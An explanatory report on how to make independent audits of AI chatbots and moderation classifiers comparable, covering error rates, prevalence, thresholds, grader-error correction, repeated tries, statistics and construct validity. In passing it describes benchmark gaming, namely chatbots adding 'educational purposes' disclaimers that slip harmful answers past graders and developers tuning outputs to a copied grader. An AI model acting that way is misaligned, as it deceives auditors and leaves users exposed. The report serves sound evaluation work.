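# Standards for comparable independent audits of AI models and moderation classifiers

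## Audits of AI models and moderation classifiers: the basic ideas

An audit of artificial intelligence (AI) examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports the findings. The audit is independent when the examiner is outside the company and free of its control. Independent examiners audit both AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, which produce text or carry out tasks, and moderation classifiers, which score or label content by whether it breaks a rule. Websites use these classifiers to find posts they may want to remove. Both kinds of audit use test items, correct answers, error rates, and as much access as the company will give. Two auditors can seldom compare their results, and many of the reasons are choices that each auditor makes before testing begins.

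Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, notes that people often use interchangeably the terms "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak spots). *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit broadly, as any evaluation of an AI system that is independent of its development and serves accountability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, verification as confirming one specific claim, and an audit as a systematic examination of evidence that gives other people assurance. They also want audits of the most advanced developers to rest on deep access to non-public information. An academic who queries a moderation service, measures its errors and publishes them has carried out an audit on the broad definition, but one that falls well short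 of what Brundage and colleagues describe. It is simplest to keep "evaluation" for a test that measures what a system does. An audit may then contain many evaluations, or none if the auditor only reads a company's records.

Audits of ordinary computer systems long predate audits of AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) traces standards for auditing such systems back at least to the 1990s. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the auditing of AI to a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues, *Auditing Algorithms*. Since then, lawmakers have required some audits, companies have commissioned others to find risks in their own products, and other organisations have run audits to tell the public what a company is doing.

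### One chatbot test and one classifier test

AILuminate tests whether chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a fixed way of scoring them), developed it with many outside contributors. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, in which the tester sends the chatbot prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Each exchange is one prompt and one answer. A grader (the person or model that judges each answer) applies a written standard for what counts as a violating answer. The percentage of violating answers determines which of five grades the chatbot gets. "Excellent" requires no more than 0.1% violating answers. The other four grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference score,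 which comes from the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models.

The classifier example is *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of hate-speech detection in five commercial services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Google's sister company Jigsaw. Each company offers its service through an application programming interface (API), which lets a website's software send in a piece of text and get back scores. The website chooses a threshold, the score above which a text counts as hate speech, and decides what to do with texts above it, such as deleting them, adding a warning label or sending them to a human moderator. The researchers ran the services on texts from four datasets, each text already labelled as hateful or not. Those labels served as the ground truth, the answers a tester treats as correct.

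A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. Two classifiers can have similar accuracy but very different error rates. On ToxiGen, a dataset of hate speech that mostly avoids slurs, Google's service classified 62.7% of texts correctly and Jigsaw's Perspective API 61.6%. But Google's wrongly flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4%. A website that switched from Google's service to Perspective would silence fewer users but leave more of them exposed to hate speech.

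Part of that gap may come from the threshold, and Hartmann and colleagues suspect that threshold settings explain some of the errors they counted. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless posts but lets more hate speech through. Perspective ranked the ToxiGen texts quite well, giving a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. Prevalence, the share of harmful items in the material, was also artificial, since half of the texts in each dataset were hateful, probably a far larger share than on most websites.

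In both examples the testers needed very little access, meaning permission to see or use parts of the system. Hartmann and colleagues had "black-box" access, so they could send texts and read scores but could not inspect the classifier's internal parameters or its training data. Mökander and colleagues borrow a scale of access levels. An auditor at the low end works from public information, one in the middle can manipulate the model itself, and one at the top also sees the training data, the company's internal processes and the reasons for its design choices.

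### Three jobs that go by the name of audit

When a company announces that its AI has passed an audit, the auditor may have tested a component, tested a deployed system, or checked the company's compliance with a rule or standard. These audits require different evidence, and passing one is weak evidence about the others.

Testing a component means running a model or a classifier on its own, without the rest of the deployed system. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes the model as the engine and the system as the whole product around it, including document search, tools, and input and output filters. The risks change with these parts. For example, a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy.

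An experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, shows how badly a component result can travel. They put harmful questions to five small open models, first alone and then with Wikipedia articles attached, as a chatbot with document search would have. When one of the articles contained the answer, the model Qwen-2.5-7B went from answering 15.9% of the harmful questions correctly to answering 82.9%. All five models got worse in this sense, which is perhaps unsurprising. The more awkward result for auditors is that the order changed as well. Qwen was the third safest of the five on its own and the least safe with the articles, so a buyer who ranked the bare models would have ranked the finished products wrongly. (The researchers ran the test once, and without the extra filters that a commercial product would probably have.)

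The same gap exists for moderation classifiers, though people mention it less. The score from an API is one component of a news site's moderation system, which also includes the site's threshold, human reviewers and choice of penalties. Some sites send only borderline cases to a human. An error rate for Perspective is therefore not the error rate of any comment section that uses it.

Testers also do not always distinguish components from complete systems. Ghosh and colleagues note that they accessed some chatbots through the developers' APIs, where the developer can add safeguards, while open models often depend on the user to install the recommended filters. A list of grades can therefore mix complete products with models tested on their own.

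Auditors check compliance mostly through documents and interviews. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) calls this a governance audit and describes it as largely qualitative. The auditor reviews how the company identifies risks, who is responsible for what, and what happens in an emergency. The criteria may come from law. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to manage their data properly, document their systems and keep logs. An auditor can check each of these without prompting the system. Where no adequate standard exists, Mökander and colleagues recommend a risk audit, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about what could go wrong.

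There is an argument for auditing the company as well as the product. Manheim and colleagues point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that leave no visible trace in the finished model, so a test of that model may miss the problem. Brundage and colleagues add that a model can cause harm inside the company without ever reaching the public. They warn against "abstraction errors", where someone examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. Examining only the company risks the same error. A company could keep excellent records and still sell a classifier that misses three quarters of veiled hate speech, and only a test would reveal it.

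### What the two kinds of test share, and where they part

Stripped down, the chatbot test and the classifier test have the same five parts.

| Part | Chatbot test (AILuminate) | Classifier test (Hartmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of inputs | Prompts in 12 hazard categories | Texts from four labelled datasets |
| Rule | A written standard for violating answers | Each dataset's own idea of hate speech |
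| Judgement of each output | A grader reads the answer | A program compares the service's label with the stored one |
| Error rate | Share of answers that violate the standard | False positive and false negative rates |
| Claim about the world | How well the chatbot resists harmful requests | Whose speech the service wrongly flags, and whom it fails to protect |

Audits of classifiers and chatbots differ in how the output is judged. A classifier returns a label, which the tester compares with the correct label already on file for that text. A chatbot writes new text that has no stored label, so someone or something has to read it and judge it.

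Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Judges the Judges?* that labelling prompts is no substitute for labelling answers, because a question's risk differs from an answer's safety. A chatbot can refuse a plainly harmful question, and it can expand an innocent-looking one into usable instructions. The researchers therefore labelled 37,660 question-answer pairs, from four chatbots that each answered 9,415 questions in Chinese. Three AI models judged every pair, and a fourth judged the pairs on which they disagreed. Three human experts then checked samples, from 20% of the unanimous cases up to 80% of the cases where the three models had given three different verdicts. After these checks, 465 pairs were still labelled "disputed".

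This is expensive, and the expense recurs because each new chatbot writes new answers that need new judgements. Testers can reuse a labelled set of hateful and harmless posts whenever they test a new classifier. The recurring expense is the main reason testers use software to judge chatbot answers.

The labels in a hate-speech dataset are also subjective judgements, which people made before the audit. Hartmann and colleagues found that definitions of hate speech varied between datasets and between services, and that some services did not clearly define their categories. They had to decide which of a service's categories best matched each dataset, and then used the highest score among those categories. Another auditor could reasonably have chosen different categories and reported different error rates.

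### The grader is a classifier too

The Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes automated evaluations as tests that score each item without direct human judgement, often using a language model to do the scoring. In a safety test, the scoring model decides whether a piece of text breaks a content rule, which is also what a moderation classifier does.

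Ghosh and colleagues built the grader for the AILuminate benchmark from general language models and guard models, which are moderation classifiers that developers use to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They trained several of these models further on human-labelled answers and combined their results. Like any other classifier, the grader has a tunable threshold and two error rates. The team chose to keep the number of missed violations low and accepted many false alarms in return. They still judged the grader's mistakes to be the largest source of error in the benchmark, large enough that a chatbot's plausible range can span several grades.

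They also keep the grader's exact make-up secret. A developer with a copy could use it as a guard model to block every answer it would flag. The chatbot would then score perfectly, but every harmful answer that the grader misses would still get through.

The two fields overlap. OpenAI's classifier, one of the five services in the hate-speech audit, is a filter for ChatGPT, so an audit of it is also an audit of one part of a chatbot product. Researchers use Perspective as a grader to measure how toxic language models are. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists the graders from HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots, alongside ordinary guard models.

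Auditors can therefore test a grader with the methods they use on any classifier, and some have begun to. Yang and colleagues used one set of labels both to measure their four chatbots and to test seven automatic safety judges. On questions the team had disguised to get past safeguards, no judge was both the best at detecting unsafe answers and the least prone to false alarms. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses one statistical method, designed for imperfect judges, to assess both a toxicity classifier and a chatbot's safety. But most evaluation pipelines, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), still either treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

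Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three well-known guard models, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, classify the same chatbot answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.66 between LlamaGuard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

### The three comparisons people want

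A buyer choosing between chatbots wants to compare **two developers under one auditor**. The auditor can at least keep the test the same for both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders across models, but allows more flexibility in prompts and settings. An evaluator who wants to learn the most that each model can do may need to adapt the prompts to each one, an effort known as elicitation.

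Using the same grader for every chatbot does not guarantee that they are treated equally. Ghosh and colleagues argue that their grader's false alarms have a limited effect on the grades, because the reference models suffer from the same bias. That holds only if the grader errs about equally often on every chatbot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on what it reads, so they do not in general carry over from one AI agent (a model that acts in several steps) to another. This may also happen with chatbots. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found answers that gave the harmful information correctly but escaped the "unsafe" label, some of them because the model had added that the content was for educational purposes only. A chatbot that habitually adds that phrase would probably look safer than it is.

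Regulators and journalists may instead face **one developer under two auditors**. If the findings differ, the cause may be the test items, the rule, the grader or the access rather than the developer's system. For example, the three guard models classified the same answers and flagged similar shares overall (14% for LlamaGuard, 17% for ShieldGemma and 20% for WildGuard). On answers about financial crime, however, they flagged 17.2%, 0.8% and 23.0% respectively. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, with no separate policy for fraud, so its low figure may well be correct by its own rule. An auditor using ShieldGemma could therefore report almost no problem where an auditor using WildGuard reported a serious one, even if both calculated correctly.

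The last comparison is of **one system at two dates**, which is needed to tell whether a product has improved or an old finding still holds. Hartmann and colleagues ran their two main experiments in March and April 2024, repeated them in June and July, and got consistent results, which is reassuring about those months. But the developers of three of the five services did not disclose the date of the model behind the API, so an outsider who saw different results would struggle to say what had changed. Chatbots can change faster. Manheim and colleagues report that ChatGPT's underlying model changed twice and that it gained image generation, all in less than a year. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

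The standard a model is graded against can also change. Suppose a chatbot gives violating answers 2% of the time and AILuminate's reference score is also 2%. The chatbot earns a "Good". If better open models later lower the reference score to 1%, the same chatbot giving the same answers drops to "Fair".

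## When two audit results can be compared: the measurement theory

An unchanged chatbot's rating can correctly fall from "Good" to "Fair" because other models have improved. A lot of disagreement between auditors also involves no mistake. Two auditors can examine the same system correctly and publish numbers that differ by a factor of five because each measured something different.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful: the two numbers must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each number must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They discuss the share of harmful requests on which testers get an AI model to misbehave, but they think the argument applies to other evaluations too. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on the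 old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, a flaw that recruiting more patients would not fix.

Prevalence, the threshold and the number of tries can all change the quantity being measured, while grader errors and small samples distort only the estimate of it.

### Prevalence and precision

Consider an illustrative classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts (its sensitivity, also called recall) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A website's moderators will probably ask how many of the posts in their queue are really harmful. That is the classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and it depends on prevalence:

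precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless posts, the classifier flags 450 harmful posts and 10 harmless ones, so its precision is 450/460, or about 98%. On 100,000 posts from a website where 0.5% are harmful, the same classifier with the same threshold and error rates catches 450 of the 500 harmful posts but also flags 2% of the 99,500 harmless ones, which is 1,990 posts. Its precision is then 450/2,440, or about 18%. The drop is entirely due to the smaller share of harmful posts on the website.

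Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, rises from 94% on the test set to 98% on the website. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.5% on the website. An auditor who moved from the test set to the website would find higher accuracy but much lower precision, so whether the classifier appeared to improve would depend on which measure the auditor reported.

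The false positive and false negative rates are safer to compare, because the first is measured only on harmless items and the second only on harmful ones. A reader can calculate precision at any prevalence from these two rates, but can't recover the rates from precision alone.

Even the error rates depend on which harmless items the auditor used. *HateDay* (2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on a representative sample of one day's Twitter posts and found that academic datasets largely overestimate the classifiers' performance. One major reason was that offensive but non-hateful posts were much more common than hate speech, and the classifiers gave many of them high scores.

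Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary posts and 20% of posts that are offensive but harmless. Its overall false positive rate is just under 2% on a website where 5% of harmless posts are offensive, and 4.8% on one where 20% are. Adjusting for the prevalence of harmful posts would not remove that difference, so the auditor also has to describe the harmless posts.

### One classifier, many pairs of error rates

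Each threshold gives a classifier a different pair of error rates. For a threshold t, the definitions are simple counts:

false positive rate at t = harmless items scoring t or more / all harmless items

sensitivity at t = harmful items scoring t or more / all harmful items

An illustrative classifier A might behave like this:

| Threshold | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
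|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 4% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% |

One auditor tests classifier A at a threshold of 0.5 and reports that it misses 12% of harmful items. Another tests it at 0.9 and reports that it misses 60%. Both are right. Suppose classifier B catches 75% of the same harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of the same harmless ones. With A's threshold at 0.5, neither classifier is clearly better, since A catches more harmful items but also flags twice as many harmless ones. Raising A's threshold to 0.6 shows that A is better at B's rate of wrong flags, because both then wrongly flag 2% of harmless items, while A catches 80% of harmful ones and B catches 75%.

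A fair comparison fixes one error rate and compares the other, or reports both rates at every threshold as a ROC curve. The curve is often summarised by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For Perspective on ToxiGen, this was about 83%. The area measures how well a classifier ranks items, but a website's users are affected by its errors at the one threshold the website uses.

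Comparing classifiers at a 1% false positive rate assumes that each can be tuned to that rate, and some can't. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one, which left almost no room for tuning. Under a 1% limit on false positives, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Reporting only that result would be accurate for the limit but unfair to a customer who runs the guard at its normal setting, so it makes sense to report results at both settings.

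Many guard models answer only "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026) turns this answer into a score by using the probability that the model assigns to its first word. An auditor can then plot performance across all thresholds, but only if the developer gives the auditor access to those probabilities. *TWGuard* plots precision against recall because that curve doesn't depend on a single threshold. Precision still depends on prevalence, so two such curves are comparable only if the test sets contain similar shares of harmful items.

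A threshold that produces 1% false positives on one sample may produce 3% on the next, so the auditor should also report the rate the classifier achieved. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) divides the achieved rate by the target, so 1 means on target. The paper studies classifiers whose threshold stays fixed while the developer updates the underlying model. It counts a classifier as damaged if its false positives at least doubled or fell by at least half.

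A calculation error can also make a reported rate wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated the error rates of 21 classifiers from their stored scores. The public code had estimated some rates by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the curve, when it should have counted items at the chosen threshold. One classifier's reported false positive rate was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

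### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader has a sensitivity and a specificity (the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes, or one minus its false positive rate). The harm rate it reports mixes real harms with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

This is the bottom half of the precision formula again, since the observed rate is just the share of answers that the grader flags.

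Suppose two auditors grade the same 1,700 answers, of which 100 (5.9%) are harmful. The first auditor's grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, so it flags 90 of the harmful answers and 80 of the 1,600 harmless ones, and the auditor reports a rate of 10%. The second auditor's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, so it flags 80 harmful answers and 16 harmless ones, and the auditor reports 5.6%. A newspaper comparing these figures could conclude that the company had nearly halved its rate of harmful answers, when only the grader had changed.

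The 5.6% is close to the truth partly by luck, because the 20 harms the grader missed nearly cancel its 16 false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out which way the error goes. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below a break-even point, and too low when it is above:

break-even point = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

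The grader that reported 10% has a break-even point of 33%, so it overstates the harm rate of any reasonably safe chatbot. The other grader's break-even point is 4.8%.

False alarms matter more when the chatbot is safer. If a chatbot's true rate were exactly 0.1%, the limit for AILuminate's top grade, a grader with a specificity of 0.99 would report about 1.1%, and nearly all of that would be false alarms.

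If the auditor knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, some algebra recovers the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the illustration, (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) gives 5.9%, and the other auditor's numbers also give 5.9%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate prevalence from an imperfect test.

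The auditor has to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have labelled and the grader has also judged. That adds uncertainty. Leaving aside some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / test answers + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / harmful calibration answers + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / harmless calibration answers] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

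Suppose the first auditor's calibration set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers. The corrected rate is then 5.9%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points, even though the test has 1,700 answers. Almost 90% of the variance comes from the 100 harmless calibration answers. Labelling 180 harmless answers and 20 harmful ones would cut the margin to about 4 points at roughly the same cost. Lee and colleagues recommend this kind of uneven split, which the auditor can choose after a small pilot. Their method assumes the human labels are correct, so it can't help where people disagree about what counts as harmful.

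Two auditors who both publish corrected rates are in a much better position than two who publish raw ones. But the correction works only if the grader's error rates are right for the particular chatbot. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both misbehave on exactly 50% of requests and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The systems nevertheless appear to misbehave 46% and 60% of the time. (Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second.)

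Calibrating the grader once and applying the same correction to every chatbot saves on expensive human labels. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) is more concerned about cases where the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer. In the earlier illustration, a second chatbot might also give harmful answers 5.9% of the time, but add disclaimers that lower the grader's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60. The grader would flag 8.2% of its answers, and the shared correction would turn that into 3.8%. The second chatbot would then look about a third safer than the first, even though both give harmful answers equally often.

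The denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses, and dividing by a small J magnifies calibration errors. Fiedler had one AI model judge two others on biology questions and got a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model before sharing a correction, which gives up some of the saving from sharing. That still seems right for an audit, where a company's reputation may depend on the ranking.

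### One try or a hundred

Chatbots usually answer with some randomness, so a prompt that fails to produce harm the first time may produce it on the tenth. If each try fails (that is, produces a harmful answer) with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one failure in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the probability p of failure on a single try is 1%, the probability of at least one failure in a hundred independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. An auditor who asks each question once would report a failure rate of 1%, while one who asks it a hundred times and counts any failure would report 63%.

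Both figures are useful, the first for describing what a typical user will meet and the second for describing what a persistent user can get. But comparing them is misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 tries at each request and another scored 31% with one try.

It would be convenient if a reader could use the formula to convert one auditor's result into the other's. Usually this is impossible, because prompts differ. All three of these illustrative chatbots fail on 1% of single tries:

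| How the failures are spread | One try | At least one failure in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 63% |
| A tenth of prompts fail 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| A hundredth of prompts always fail, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

Chouldechova and colleagues gave small open chatbots 100 harmful prompts and collected 49 answers to each prompt at each of several randomness settings. The one-try rate, meaning the share of single answers that were harmful, stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose with randomness, because harmful answers that had been concentrated in a few prompts spread across many. A reader needs the results for each prompt to convert between the two measures.

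A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so submitting a post a hundred times amounts to one try. To get another try, a user usually has to reword the post, and these tries are probably not independent. An auditor who reports a result over k tries therefore needs to say what changed between them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to document how they combine repeated tries. It suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk and averages for typical performance.

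### How much of the difference is chance

Suppose one chatbot gives harmful answers to 4% of 500 prompts and another to 6% of a different 500 (the numbers are illustrative). That is 20 failures against 30. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that the evaluator might have used. The standard error measures how much a result would vary from one draw to another. For a failure rate p on n prompts, and for the difference between two rates, it is:

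standard error of a rate = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

standard error of a difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the 2-point gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −0.7 to +4.7 points. Because the interval includes zero, the second chatbot may be no worse than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, the auditors would need about 1,900 prompts for each chatbot.

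**Paired comparison** is cheaper. If both chatbots answer the same 500 prompts, the auditor can compare them prompt by prompt, and the difficulty of the prompts largely cancels out. Say that both fail on 15 prompts, the first alone fails on 5, and the second alone fails on 15. The totals are still 20 and 30. But the standard error now depends on the prompts where the two chatbots differ:

paired standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n

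where a and b are the numbers of prompts on which only one of them failed. This gives 0.9 points and an interval from about +0.3 to +3.7, which excludes zero. If the chatbots had never failed on the same prompt, pairing would have gained nothing. Miller calls the gain "free", since models tend to find the same questions hard. It is free to one auditor who tests two chatbots. Two auditors with separate secret test sets can't have it at all, and neither can a reader who sees only the totals.

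**Clustered items** cause the opposite problem, a test that looks more precise than it is. An auditor might write 50 scenarios and reword each one ten times, or build hateful test posts from templates by swapping in different groups. The resulting 500 items are not 500 independent pieces of evidence. With equal clusters of m items whose results have correlation r within each cluster:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

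If r is 0.5, an illustrative value, the 500 items provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect in a real reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error.

The usual formula for standard error doesn't work well when failures are rare, as they are in audits of safe systems. If a chatbot has no failures in 300 trials, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the chatbot never fails. A better approach is to calculate the highest failure rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. By this rule, an auditor would need about 3,000 trials with no failures, judged by a perfect grader, to support a claim that the failure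 rate is below 0.1%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars are unreliable on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones, which standard software can calculate and which don't shrink to zero width when every item passes. They also found that even Miller's adjusted standard errors were too small when there were few clusters. The two papers barely conflict, since Miller was mostly writing about large tests, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual method when there are thousands of items. If a large test of a safe system finds only a few failures, the auditor should probably still follow Bowyer and colleagues.

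Asking a chatbot each question several times averages out the randomness in its answers but doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, asking every question twice cuts the score's variance by a third, and no amount of repetition cuts it by more than two thirds.

The right error bar also depends on what the auditor is claiming. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Using results from 22 models, the paper identifies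 pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two auditors using different measures could therefore disagree about whether one model beats another, even if they have the same data and neither has made an error.

The researchers also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate how hard each question is and how able each model is. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. NIST wants evaluators to choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. An auditor could make that disclosure in as little as a paragraph.

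### Construct validity

All of these calculations assume that the test measures the right thing. The degree to which it does is called construct validity, and a larger sample doesn't improve it. Suppose every hateful post in a hate-speech test contains a slur. A filter that only matches a list of slurs would score very well. With 100,000 such posts the error bars would be tiny, but the result would be almost no evidence of how well the filter detects veiled hate.

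*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in 445 benchmarks for language models, using 29 expert reviewers. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also covered papers from leading academic conferences up to 2024, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies released on their own. Still, better reviewing would be very unlikely to raise the 16.0% to an adequate level.

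One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles awkward ones. This is a problem only when someone reuses the questions to support a broader claim than the exam was designed for. More than a quarter of the benchmarks drew at least some of their items from whatever data was easily available.

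Safety tests can have a similar problem. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten prompts from a published test that were meant to make a chatbot break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one of the prompts would clearly break the rules, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. A chatbot that helpfully answered all ten would get the worst possible score, mostly for behaviour that its developer may well allow.

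Automatic grading can make matters worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to automate creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can score. Checking whether a chatbot refused, for instance, is much easier than checking whether its answer would have helped someone do harm. An auditor who measures safety by counting refusals will mark down a chatbot that gives a harmless, useful answer to an alarming question.

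Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define what they are measuring and say what the definition leaves out. They also recommend measuring each part separately if the concept has several, and choosing items by a deliberate sampling method. When two auditors both report on "hate speech", the definition matters most, because a reader with enough detail can adjust for different prevalences and can often correct for different graders. No formula converts a rate under one definition into a rate under another, so the auditors would have to label the same items under both definitions and see how often the labels differ.

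A further check, taken from psychological testing, is whether two tests that are meant to measure the same thing give results that agree across many systems, and agree less with the results of tests of something else. Bean and colleagues found that only 35.2% of the benchmark papers compared their results with those from a similar benchmark. NIST describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026.

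## Labelled tests of moderation classifiers

An auditor can remove one big source of disagreement by sending the same labelled set of harmful and harmless texts to several moderation classifiers. The auditor must still decide how to turn each company's output into a verdict and whose definition of harm the labels should follow. Careful researchers have made these choices differently and, as a result, reached quite different conclusions about the same service.

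### Five services on four datasets

Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to the five commercial services. Their main comparison used four datasets. ToxiGen (about 7,800 texts) is partly machine-written and mostly avoids slurs. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC; 33,000 texts) contains stereotypes and veiled insults from real posts. HateXplain (14,000) has short, explicit posts, and Civil Comments (50,000) has longer comments.

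Each service scores a text on its own list of categories. Amazon's list has seven, including "hate speech" and "insult", while Google's has sixteen, including "toxic", "politics" and "finance". The researchers used the highest score among the matching categories, which probably makes a service with more of them more likely to flag a text, since it has more chances to score high. The paper gives a cut-off of 0.5 for a later experiment but doesn't state one for the main comparison, so another auditor couldn't reproduce those verdicts from the paper alone.

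Each cell below gives the share of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, then the share of hateful texts that it missed.

| Service | ToxiGen (veiled) | SBIC (veiled) | HateXplain (explicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
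| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

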